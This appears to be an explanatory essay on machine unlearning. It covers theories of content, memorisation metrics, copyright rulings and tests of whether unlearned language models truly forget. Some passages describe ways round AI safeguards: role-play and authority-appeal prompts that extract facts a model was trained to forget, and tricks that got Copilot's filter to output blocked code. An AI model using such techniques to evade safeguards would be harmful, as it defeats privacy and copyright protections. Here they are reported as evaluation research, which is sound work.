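The newsletter passes easily. In worlds where Wyatt is Camila's son, the sentence is true exactly when she drove him to the regatta. She could also have driven him there if they were unrelated. So the remainder is "Camila Flores drove Wyatt Ross to the regatta", and the developer can keep it.

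Subtracting "Camila and Wyatt are related" from "Camila's child is Wyatt" leaves no coherent remainder. Among the worlds where they are related, the second sentence is true if they are parent and child rather than, say, aunt and nephew. But they cannot be parent and child in a world where they are not related, so this condition cannot be extended to those worlds. Subtracting "the tomato is red" from "the tomato is scarlet" fails for the same reason. No method could therefore satisfy a request to forget that two people are related but remember how they are related.

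Subtraction works on one statement at a time. When a model could infer the removed connection from several other facts, the developer also needs the logic of contraction, which deals with whole sets of beliefs.

### Mrs T and the role of inference

All of these rules treat a proposition as something that a mind or model can have or lack on its own. Inferential-role theories deny this. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) summarises them as holding that what a mental state is about depends on the inferences that lead from it and on how it interacts with other concepts.

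Stephen Stich gave the best-known illustration in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). As a young woman, Mrs T was deeply affected by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still say that he was assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead or what an assassination is. Stich expected most people to deny that she still believed McKinley was assassinated, even though she produced the right sentence.

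An unlearned model could end up in a similar state. It might complete "Camila Flores's child is" with "Wyatt Ross" but fail to answer whether Camila is a parent or whether she is older than Wyatt. On an inferential-role theory, the model has lost the fact and kept only a string of words. That does not help Camila, because her neighbour can read the words and draw the inferences. The theory is more useful in the opposite case, where a model never states the relationship but still suggests a Mother's Day present when Wyatt asks what to buy for Camila. Tests that only look for the sentence would miss this.

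A theory that defines content by inferences must say which inferences count. It seems essential to assassination that the victim dies, but not that McKinley's killer was an anarchist. W. V. Quine argued that there is no principled way to draw this line. If he was right and every inference counts, the result is holism, the view that the content of each belief depends on all the others. Unlearning one fact would then change the content of everything else the model knows, so no developer could remove a target and leave the rest unchanged. Even "Camila's husband is Xavier" would no longer mean quite the same thing after the model unlearned a fact about Wyatt that was connected to it.

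Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore found a gap in this reasoning in *Holism* (1992). Even if nobody can believe that McKinley was assassinated without having some other beliefs, it does not follow that they must have any particular one, let alone all of them. Stich drew a different lesson from Mrs T. He thought that when we say what people believe, we judge how similar their state of mind is to our own, and that the standard of similarity shifts with the context. Either view is more practical for a developer than holism. A request to forget can list the inferences that matter, such as whether Camila has children and who Wyatt's parents are, and the model has forgotten when it can no longer make them.

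### Too coarse or too fine

A standard of sameness based on possible worlds treats too many contents as the same, while one based on strict structure treats too many as different. Bjerring and Schwarz argue that there is no standard in between.

A theory of content must treat some different sentences as having the same content. "I nearly fell" and "I almost fell" express one thought. When Euclid discovered that there are infinitely many primes, he did not make a further discovery that the number of primes is infinite. And if the content of a belief depended on the exact English words, Euclid could not have had the belief we ascribe to him, because nobody in his day spoke English. But the theory must still give "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" different contents.

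In a long chain of sentences, each can be a trivial rewording of the one before. For example, "the code to the safe is 16,777,216" can become "the code is 2 × 8,388,608", then "the code is 2 × 2 × 4,194,304", and so on. Anyone who can halve a number can check each step. After 23 steps the sentence is "the code is 2 × 2 × 2 ...", with 24 twos, and hardly anyone could see at a glance that this is the original number.

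Neighbouring sentences in the chain should have the same content, since they are so obviously equivalent. The first and last should have different contents, since someone could easily accept one and doubt the other. But if the first has the same content as the second, and the second the same as the third, then the first has the same content as the third, and by repeating this step we find that the first and last have the same content too. The only way to avoid this is to say that some two neighbours have different contents. If the break comes between the tenth and eleventh sentences, then those two count as different, while the first and tenth, which are less obviously equivalent, count as the same.

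The argument holds whether contents are sets of worlds, structures or anything else. Calling sameness vague does not help, because one can choose a chain in which neighbours definitely have the same content and the two ends definitely do not.

Translation creates the same problem in only two steps. "Woodchuck" and "whistle-pig" are English names for the same animal, and a person may know only one of them. German has a single word for both, *Waldmurmeltier*. If a request covers every translation of "there are woodchucks", and every translation of those translations, it also covers "there are whistle-pigs", even if the requester meant to distinguish the two.

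### Replies to the argument

In *Hyperintensional semantics*, Bjerring and Skipper respond by asking whether two contents are indistinguishable rather than the same. Indistinguishability need not carry across a chain of contents, just as neighbouring shades on a colour card can look alike even though the first and last do not. Two sentences count as indistinguishable if someone can show that they are equivalent within a set number of simple reasoning steps. No two sentences are indistinguishable if the limit is zero, while any two that pure reasoning can show to be equivalent are indistinguishable if there is no limit. Names such as "Marigold Finch" and "Camila Flores" remain distinguishable at any limit, because pure reasoning cannot show that they belong to one woman.

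This suits unlearning fairly well, because a request has a starting point, whereas a theory of meaning has to sort all sentences at once. The developer can remove everything within, say, ten steps of the target. If each halving or doubling counts as one step, and showing that two forms are equivalent means going from one to the other and back, then the model loses the code in every form up to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 524,288. The weakness is that the next form in the chain survives, and one multiplication turns it back into a form the developer has removed, so anyone willing to do the arithmetic can still recover the code to the safe.

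Mark Jago's theory implies only that trivially equivalent sentences never definitely differ in content. Bjerring and Skipper think this is too weak, because "*x* = *y*" and "*y* = *x*" plainly do not differ in content, and a theory should imply that. A request to forget something needs a standard at least that definite, or nobody could judge whether the developer had met the request.

Sameness may depend on purpose. Bjerring and Schwarz largely agree, since they doubt that one level of detail suits every context. Frege's test can set different levels for different readers, which is useful for unlearning. Camila should say whom she wants to keep the fact from, because the test can give one result for a stranger and another for a neighbour who knows her husband's name.

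The argument still applies even when a purpose is named, because for any reader of ordinary ability there is a chain that they can follow link by link but cannot take in at once. The chain stops being a problem only at the extremes, for instance when the reader is a burglar with a calculator and plenty of time. The owner of the safe can coherently ask for the removal of every statement from which such a burglar could work out the code, but that request is very broad.

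The standards that different purposes require also cannot be ranked on a single scale from coarse to fine. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hyperintensionality, Lois Lane knows that Clark Kent is in New York but not that Superman is, because she has no idea that they are the same man. The two statements about his location differ for describing what she knows but not for explaining why he is there, since he loves the Guggenheim Museum whatever one calls him. Other pairs of statements are the same for describing knowledge but different for explanation. A developer therefore cannot rely on one very strict standard for every kind of request.

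Timothy Williamson doubts the intuitions behind the debate. People tend to accept "Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox" and reject "Vera is a female fox because she is a vixen", although "vixen" just means "female fox". He argues that if people hear a difference where there is none, philosophers should not build theories to fit that impression. He may be right about meaning, but Camila's request concerns what actual readers will conclude, so their habits of thought matter even when they are mistaken.

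Bjerring and Schwarz see two ways forward. Philosophers can keep assigning contents that are too coarse or too fine and explain away the cases that do not fit, or they can stop looking for contents and study relations between sentences, such as saying the same thing. The second option is enough for a request to forget. The developer can define a paraphrase class as every wording that passes a stated test against the target sentence, for example that a bilingual reader who accepts one would immediately accept the other. Each wording has to be tested against the target itself. If matching any wording already in the class were enough, a series of small rewordings would bring in sentences that fail the test against the target.

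### Whether a model believes anything

These theories describe what people say and think, and it is not obvious that they apply to a language model. Chalmers thinks they largely do. He discusses propositional attitudes, which are relations such as belief and desire between a thinker and a proposition. Some are active at a given moment, and in a neural network these would be in the activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Others are available but not active, as when a sleeping person believes that Paris is the capital of France, and these would be in the weights. Unlearning mostly targets the second kind.

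Chalmers proposes thought logging, a long-term project to build a system that records a model's attitudes over time. For a model playing chess, the log might show a goal of winning and a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. With a complete log, Camila's developer could look up whether the model still held the belief about Wyatt. Chalmers expects the work to take decades and notes that a full list may be infinite. Anyone who believes that Wyatt is Camila's child arguably also believes that either Wyatt is Camila's child or the moon is made of cheese, and the same goes for any other ending. Whoever builds the log therefore has to decide which entries to include and, for unlearning, still has to decide which ones count as the same belief.

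Current methods are far from this. Chalmers notes that edits to a model's factual knowledge are fragile and seem to follow words more closely than concepts, though some look like changes of belief. For example, after researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised visitors to fly there.

Several critics deny that language models have beliefs. John Searle argued in 1980 that a program can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model that correctly completes a sentence about the world has only modelled which words are likely to come next. On that view, a model that names Wyatt knows nothing about him.

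Chalmers answers that researchers can use a thinner notion, which he calls generalised propositional attitudes. A thermostat has no mind, but in a reasonable sense it represents the temperature and has the goal of reaching 70 degrees. He thinks such states can explain behaviour without settling whether AI systems have minds. This is a sensible way to proceed, but it does not help much in deciding whether two states have the same content. A thermostat does not have to distinguish "it is 60 degrees" from "it is 10 degrees below the target", so nothing in its behaviour shows which of the two it represents.

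*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, and favours treating belief as a matter of degree. Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein have proposed four criteria for calling an internal state a belief, which a state can meet more or less fully. They also insist that the model must use the information the state carries. Chalmers similarly allows for cases between having a belief and lacking one. If a model's answers change with the phrasing of the question, it may have no stable belief to remove.

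What counts as the same piece of knowledge may also depend on the kind of system. Language agents combine a language model with plans and memories written in ordinary language. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many theories of belief imply that such agents can have beliefs, although philosophers who tie belief to the inner workings of human minds may disagree. If an agent's notes contain "Camila's child is Wyatt", the developer has to delete that sentence as well as change the weights.

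Williams and colleagues also distinguish a representation's content, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, the pattern inside the model that represents it. Camila's request is about a content, but a developer can only change vehicles. If the model uses one vehicle for her tie to Wyatt in both English and Spanish, removing it removes the fact in both languages. If the model learned the English and Spanish sentences separately, the developer has two vehicles to remove, even though the sentences have the same content under any theory that lets translations share one.

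## Removing a passage: sameness of wording

By the narrowest standard, two passages contain the same piece of knowledge only if their wording is the same. The target is then a particular sequence of words, and a model has forgotten it when it no longer produces that sequence, even if it can still report the same facts in other words. According to Qiu and colleagues, most unlearning requests are for the removal of specific sequences of text, for reasons of privacy, copyright or safety.

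A computer can check whether two strings are identical, so a developer who uses exact wording as the standard needs no theory of meaning. But few people who want a passage removed would be satisfied if the model still produced it with one comma changed. If near copies also count, someone has to decide how similar to the original they must be.

### Testing whether a model can recite a passage

A tester splits the passage in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix) and compares the model's continuation with the real one. For the newsletter's sentence "Camila Flores drove her son, Wyatt Ross, to the regatta", the prefix could be "Camila Flores drove her son,". If the model continues with "Wyatt Ross, to the regatta", it has probably memorised the sentence.

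A longer passage would be better. A model that learned about Wyatt from the local paper could fill in his name without having seen the newsletter, but it is very unlikely to reproduce a long text by chance. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) used passages of 50 tokens (words or fragments of words). They gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether it produced exactly the next 25.

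They also had the model always choose the most likely next token. This gives the same result every time, but it shows only the model's first choice. Chatbots usually choose with some randomness, so a passage that never appears in this test may still reach an occasional user. Qiu and colleagues report that, under the most common definition of memorisation, a model has memorised a text if at least one prompt gets it to reproduce the text. Researchers first tried the exact prefix and have since tried many other kinds of prompt, but a tester who finds nothing may still not have tried a prompt that works.

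The tester must also decide how closely the texts have to match. One measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. In some experiments, Liu and colleagues count a continuation as a match if it is more than 90% similar by this measure. MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books, uses ROUGE-L, a metric first developed to score automatic summaries.

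### How ROUGE-L scores overlap

ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that series has L words, then:

recall = L ÷ number of words in the original

precision = L ÷ number of words in the model's text

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

Recall is the share of the original that the model reproduced, and precision is the share of the model's text that matches the original. F1 combines them and is high only if both are high.

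"Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross" has six words when split at the spaces. The table gives scores for two sentences a model might write instead.

| The model writes | Words in common, in order | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wyatt Ross is the son of Camila Flores" (true) | Wyatt, Ross | 2/6 | 2/8 | 0.29 |
| "Camila Flores's child is Reid Ross" (false) | Camila, Flores's, child, is, Ross | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 |

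The true sentence also contains "is" and "Camila", but they don't add to the score because they are in the wrong order. "Flores" does not match "Flores's". A program that splits off the "'s" gives recalls of 2/7 and 6/7, which hardly changes the result.

These scores make sense if the target is the wording, because the false sentence changes only one word of the original and the true one is mostly new. If the target is the fact, the scores are backwards, because the model that correctly identifies Camila's child appears to have nearly forgotten, while the model that gets the child wrong appears to remember.

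Researchers usually treat a lower score on the forget set as better, but a developer can lower the score by making the model rephrase, refuse or write gibberish. Zero is also the wrong goal under the retraining standard. A model that never saw the passage would still score above zero, since any two English texts of some length share words such as "the" and "of". If the developer has such a model, its score is a better target.

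### MUSE's two measures

MUSE scores wording and facts separately, as VerbMem (verbatim memorisation) and KnowMem (knowledge memorisation). *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) explains that VerbMem is the ROUGE-L F1 score of the model's continuation of a passage. For KnowMem, the MUSE researchers told GPT-4 to write questions about the material that could not be answered from common knowledge alone. They also told it to give each answer as the shortest sufficient phrase, copied exactly from the text.

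Wording also affects the knowledge score, because testers compare the model's answers with the copied phrases. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses ROUGE-L F1 for this comparison as well. If the question is who Camila's child is and the copied phrase is "Wyatt Ross", the correct answer "Her son is called Wyatt" scores 0.29 and the wrong answer "Reid Ross" scores 0.5. A person or a second model could judge the answers more reliably.

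A novelist who objects to a chatbot reciting her book needs a low VerbMem score but may not mind a high KnowMem score, since anyone is free to discuss a novel. MUSE nevertheless treats low scores on both as success. Removing a book's wording can also damage permitted knowledge about the book. *GROM* (2026), which still uses both measures, weighted the retain set eight times as heavily for the books as for the news articles, to preserve closely related knowledge that the model was allowed to keep.

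### Blocking exact copies

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) showed in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that blocking exact copies helps little. They built a filter that checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete a run of, say, ten tokens that occurs in the training data, the model has to choose another token. To save space, they stored only runs that occur more than once, which took 1.6 gigabytes for 800 gigabytes of training text.

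The models produced near copies instead of exact ones, with misspellings, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". Ippolito and colleagues found a similar weakness in GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. With the option on, Copilot would not complete a famous function from the video game Quake. When the researchers typed the beginning of the function as a comment, or gave its variables French names, Copilot wrote out the rest.

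They then counted memorised passages again with a looser test, which required a score above 0.75 on BLEU, another measure of shared wording. In the worst case this doubled the count. They chose the threshold by looking at examples and warned that it could produce both false positives and false negatives.

The models in these experiments are now old, but later researchers had the same trouble with near copies. The goldfish loss, a remedy attempted in 2024, skips some of the tokens in each passage during training so that the model never learns the whole passage. Liu and colleagues found that this can fail if the training data contain several versions of a passage and a different set of tokens is skipped in each.

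### Deleted passages that come back

A filter does not change a model's weights. Liu and colleagues took a much more thorough approach, deleting the passages from the training data and training a new model from scratch. The new model meets the retraining standard by construction.

They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. Their main model, with 1.6 billion weights, could complete 151,598 passages of 50 tokens. They deleted every exact occurrence of those passages and trained again. The retrained models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

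The researchers searched the original training data for the sources of a few such passages, chosen at random, and found near duplicates every time. Many of the passages came from templates. For example, one website uses the same questions about a family's origin and crest for every surname. A model trained on the page about the Ragsdales can complete the deleted page about the McSweeneys. Another deleted passage contained a standard definition of dyslexia after an introductory heading. The exact filter removed only text that matched all 50 tokens, so it would have missed the same definition under another heading.

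Liu and colleagues also tried to catch near duplicates with filters that look for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. If we count whole words as tokens, "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross" contains four 3-grams, from "Camila Flores's child" to "is Wyatt Ross". The true paraphrase in the table above shares none of them, while the false sentence shares two. A filter with a small n catches more near copies but also deletes more text that isn't a copy.

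With n = 10, the filter kept 98.4% of the training data. With n = 5, it kept only 69%, a loss of over ten billion tokens, and the retrained model still completed about 1% of the memorised passages. Most of these were patterns that a model can continue without having memorised them, such as counting in Roman numerals. The exact filter removed too little and the 5-gram filter removed far too much. Liu and colleagues doubt that any single n suits every case.

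The 40% figure probably overstates the problem for a publisher, because so much of the surviving text was boilerplate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which set up the same kind of removal with a different model, also found many software licences among the memorised texts. But famous quotations also survived, and a much-quoted newspaper article could survive in the same way. A newspaper that wants an article removed should therefore ask for reprints and long quotations to be included in the forget set too.

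Liu and colleagues then tested the opposite case, in which a model learns to recite a text it was never given. They took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters, one of them from a New York Times article, and made 2,000 altered versions of each. When they replaced about half of the tokens at random, differently in each version, even a model with half a billion weights learned to recite the original. Randomly changing the capitalization generally worked too. Cutting the text into short chunks with random tokens around them mostly failed. Larger models were better overall at reciting the originals, so the problem may be worse in today's much larger systems.

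A search for shared n-grams would miss most of these altered copies if n were large enough, so an auditor who relied on it could conclude that the training data never contained the article. Liu and colleagues also warn that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a particular text. A developer who has to guarantee that the model won't produce it needs to control the outputs as well.

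### Where wording is the right standard

Wording matters most in copyright, which protects an author's expression but not the ideas or facts expressed. The local paper can object if a chatbot recites its report on the regatta, but not if the chatbot only states who drove Wyatt there. Removal for copyright reasons therefore goes too far if it also removes the fact.

Copyright also covers more than exact copies. A translated song may share no words with the original, but the translator generally needs permission to publish it. A bare statement such as "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross", however, is too plain to be protected, even if a model repeats it exactly. The EU Court of Justice has held that individual words are not creative, and that an author's creativity lies in choosing, arranging and combining them. An overlap score gives creative and routine lines the same weight, so it can help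 find suspicious passages but cannot establish whether one infringes copyright.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

If a model can recite a song, the text on the user's screen and whatever in the weights lets the model recite it may each be a copy. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether an AI model's weights contain copies.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. When GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a certain song were, it produced altered but clearly recognisable versions without searching the web. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), holds that both the outputs and the memorised lyrics in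 the weights were unlawful copies.

OpenAI argued that its models reflect patterns from the whole of their training data, and that users can get them to produce almost anything. As an example, it submitted a riddle with thirteen questions, one of which asked for the product of six and six. The combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because GEMA's lawyers had obtained the lyrics without such steering. The court also ruled out coincidence because of the length and complexity of the lyrics.

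In the court's view, a model contains a copy of the lyrics if it can generate likely sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce them. The copy need not be exact or stored separately. An MP3 file counts as a copy of a song even though it leaves out part of the sound, and some image files scatter a picture's data throughout the file. A copy can exist even if retrieving it requires full access to the weights. On this reasoning, a developer cannot solve the problem with a filter or by training the model to refuse. But the model may keep what it has learned about grammar, common expressions and how meanings are related, because the court treats these as mere information.

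In the London case, Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it dropped its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. That left a claim about importing and dealing in an "infringing copy". According to the law firm CMS, the High Court held that a model could in principle be an "article" under the relevant law, but that Stable Diffusion did not contain infringing copies of Getty's works.

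The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had clear evidence that particular models could reproduce particular lyrics. The London court had to decide whether a different kind of model was itself an infringing copy under a British statute. A court could accept both that some models contain some works and that Stable Diffusion does not contain Getty's photographs. The courts mainly disagree about how directly a model must store a work for its weights to count as a copy.

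Higher courts may still overturn either ruling. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). The High Court judge allowed an appeal because reasonable lawyers could disagree about the phrase, which no court had previously applied to an AI model (transcript in The National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. OpenAI's appeal was also pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on another GEMA case.

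In that case, against the music generator Suno, LG München I (2026) ordered the company not to store five songs and the chorus of a sixth as parameters in a model in Germany, and not to distribute altered versions. That ruling is not final either. GEMA's staff and lawyers had given Suno the original lyrics, a title and a style, but no melody. They entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another, and GEMA says it chose the outputs that showed the infringement most strikingly. A test that runs each prompt once could easily have missed those outputs.

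Also in November 2026, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice suggested that Google could be liable if its Gemini models reproduce news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion concerns outputs, which a filter might control. Until the appeals are over, a developer that offers a model in Germany would be safer also removing protected wording from the weights, including near copies that a listener or reader would recognise.

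## Removing a fact however it is stated: paraphrase, language, direction and image

Camila doesn't want a chatbot to tell her neighbour, in any words, that Wyatt is her child. If her request covers every wording, the developer has to recognise the fact in sentences that nobody wrote down beforehand. People can judge a few dozen answers themselves, but a serious test of an unlearned model produces thousands, so testers usually use a program.

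### When two answers mean the same

A suitable program came from work on a different problem, detecting when a model is unsure of its answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, asked a model the same question several times and measured how much its answers varied. A model that sometimes writes "Paris" and sometimes "It's Paris" is not unsure about the capital of France, so they first grouped answers that mean the same. They counted two answers as meaning the same if each entails the other, given the question. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

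The question matters because "Wyatt Ross" is only a name, and it entails that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child only when read as an answer to "Who is Camila Flores's child?" Kuhn and colleagues therefore attached the question to each pair of answers and gave them to a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. They grouped two answers only if the label was entailment in both directions. When they labelled 300 answers by hand to check the model, it was correct about 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

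They then added up the probabilities within each group. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the shared meaning of the two Paris answers has a probability of 0.9. The same sum is useful for unlearning. Suppose a model answers the question about Camila's child with "Wyatt Ross" 50% of the time and "It's Wyatt Ross" 40% of the time. After the developer runs gradient ascent on the first answer, its frequency drops to 5%, while that of the second rises to 85%. A test that counts only the first wording would show a tenfold improvement, although the model still names Wyatt 90% of the time.

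Mutual entailment can be too strict for judging leaks. "Camila's son is Wyatt" entails that Wyatt is her child, but the reverse does not hold, so the method puts the two sentences in different groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in a later version of the method. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program separated the two answers, though the researchers thought the difference probably did not matter in that context.

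How much such a difference matters for a removal request depends on the target. If Camila wants to hide the year of her birth, an answer with the full date reveals it, but if she wants to hide only the exact day, the year alone may be harmless. A developer can therefore use mutual entailment to collect wordings of the target, but should judge the model's answers with a one-way test that counts an answer as a leak if it entails the target, whatever else it adds.

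Long answers take more work to check, since a paragraph about Camila may mention her child among a dozen other things. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split biographies into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. A tester could do the same with what an unlearned model writes about Camila.

### How a paraphrase class drifts

To save time, Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of every existing group. They assume that sameness of meaning carries along a chain of answers, but, as with the code to the safe, small differences can add up. Suppose Camila also wants the model to forget where she lives, and a lenient program accepts each of these sentences as equivalent to the one before it:

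- "Camila lives in the last house on Mill Lane."
- "Camila lives at the end of Mill Lane."
- "Camila lives near the end of Mill Lane."
- "Camila lives around Mill Lane."

The first sentence identifies a house, and the last identifies a neighbourhood. A program that starts with the first may group only the second with it. If it starts with the second, it may also include the third. The groups can therefore depend on the order in which the program compares the sentences.

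Some later systems deliberately join whole chains. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting made-up answers about images, links any two answers that entail each other, then merges all the answers that are connected, directly or through other answers. Under that rule, all four sentences about Mill Lane form one class, and a developer who removed the class would also remove the neighbourhood, which Camila may be happy for people to know.

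Comparing every wording with the target itself prevents this drift, but the program will still make mistakes. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of short answers that an entailment program had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the groups such programs form with those people form and found agreement on 80 to 89% of pairs. At an error rate of 8%, about 80 of every 1,000 wordings a developer collected would say something else, and the model might lose those facts too, so it is worth having a person read the list before training.

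### How many phrasings to test

A paraphrase class has no end, so testers can only try a sample. Suppose an unlearned model names Wyatt 5% of the time whichever phrasing the tester uses, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that a given phrasing fails is 0.95, and the chance that 20 in a row fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

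1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

With 100 phrasings, the chance of at least one leak is over 99%. To keep that chance below 5% against someone who tries 20 phrasings, the developer would have to reduce the leak rate per phrasing to about 0.26%. A clean test result doesn't prove the rate is that low, because a model that leaks 14% of the time would still get through a test of 20 phrasings without a leak about once in 20 tests.

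Different phrasings probably do not leak facts independently, because they all test the same weights. If the model has lost a fact, every phrasing should fail, and if it still has the fact, similar phrasings will often succeed together. Suppose a developer tries to remove 1,000 facts, and each of 20 phrasings recovers 50 of them. Together, the phrasings recover only 50 facts if they all recover the same ones, about 640 if the leaks are independent, and all 1,000 if no two phrasings recover the same fact. The leak rate per phrasing is 5% in each case, so a tester should also report how many facts leaked at least once.

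People trying to recover a removed fact keep what works in their phrasing and change what doesn't, so they are more likely to succeed than a random sample of phrasings suggests.

### Reworded questions

Even polite rewording of a question recovers some knowledge. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 11,906 questions about 250 people, places, films and other things that their models already knew, and had GPT-4o reword each question. Before unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.1% of the original questions and 82.0% of the reworded ones correctly. After negative preference optimization (NPO), which removed more knowledge than the other three methods they tried, it answered 49.8% and 55.6% correctly. Accuracy fell by 35 points on the original questions but only 26 on the reworded ones, so testing only the original questions would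 exaggerate the forgetting by about a third.

A determined questioner may extract much more. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested six unlearning methods. Microsoft Research presented the study on 30 November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on all 200 fictional authors in TOFU and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them.

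Two of the six methods leave the model's weights unchanged and place extra material before the user's question. They did poorly even on ordinary tests, particularly with 20 authors. The other four methods change the weights. RMU distorts the model's internal activations, while NPO, SimNPO and AltPO make the true answers less likely. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives.

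For these four, Gupta and colleagues took the 40 questions about two forgotten authors and had a second model write prompts in eight styles and revise those that failed. Some styles reworded the question or made it multiple choice, while others gave the model a role to play or appealed to authority. A third model judged how much of the true answer each response revealed.

| Method | Forget Quality (1 is best) | Responses judged to leak |
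|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

Forget Quality is TOFU's measure of how closely a model resembles one that never saw the forgotten authors. SimNPO scores almost perfectly on it, yet three quarters of its responses count as leaks. One reason may be that Forget Quality compares the probabilities the model assigns to true and false answers, not the text it generates. It also relies on a statistical test, which can easily miss a real difference when there are only 40 questions. Direct requests for the facts produced leaks 77.5 to 82.5% of the time, while multiple choice was the least successful prompt style for every method.

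It is less clear how much knowledge the leak rates represent. One of the researchers checked ten responses without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the other three, the model gave a fictional author's parents as an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer, and the judge counted this as a leak. A model not trained on anything about the author would also invent plausible occupations for the parents. Gupta and colleagues do not report a leak rate for such a model, so there is no way to tell how far 72.8% is above the rate that guessing would produce.

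Some of the answers are also easy to guess. The main example is an unlearned model that still gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Other questions contain part of the answer, such as how an author's LGBTQ+ identity influenced his work. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes this as a common flaw that makes it hard to separate information already in the model from information supplied by the test.

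Guessing cannot explain everything, though. One unlearned model reproduced, almost word for word, the training data's statement that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. So at least some of the knowledge survived, in a small model and for two authors. Giving the same prompts to a model trained without those authors would show how much.

### Other languages

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages. They discarded one poor Japanese translation and put the other 279 questions to all four models. They counted 33 leaks in 1,116 tests, or about 3%. Sixteen of the leaks were in German, and none were in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

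The study does not establish that forgetting in English carries over to other languages, because TOFU is in English and the study reports no score for the original model in the other seven languages. If the model could not answer in Hindi before unlearning, its failure to answer in Hindi afterwards is not evidence of forgetting. The scoring may also have hidden some leaks. A response counted as a leak if its ROUGE-L score, which measures shared words, was above 0.3. If the reference answers were still in English, a correct answer in Arabic script would have scored close to zero.

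Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) measured the starting point in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B in each of the five languages, including English, and asked each copy about TOFU's fictional authors in all five. They scored the answers with a multilingual entailment program, which can recognise a correct answer in different words, and had native speakers check its judgements on 50 examples per language.

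Before any unlearning, the copy trained in English scored 93 out of 100 on questions in English, but on the same questions it scored only 15 in Russian, 14 in Chinese, 11 in German and 10 in Turkish. Gupta and colleagues used a different model and partly different languages, but their model probably also did poorly outside its training language. Their 3% may therefore mostly reflect facts the model could never state in those languages, even before unlearning.

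Xiang and colleagues then trained each copy to answer "I don't know" to questions about two authors, using questions in one language at a time. The table shows the results for English and for the language in which the copy had learned the facts. All scores are for questions in that original language.

| Language in which the model learned the facts | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in the original language |
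|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 4 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 4 |
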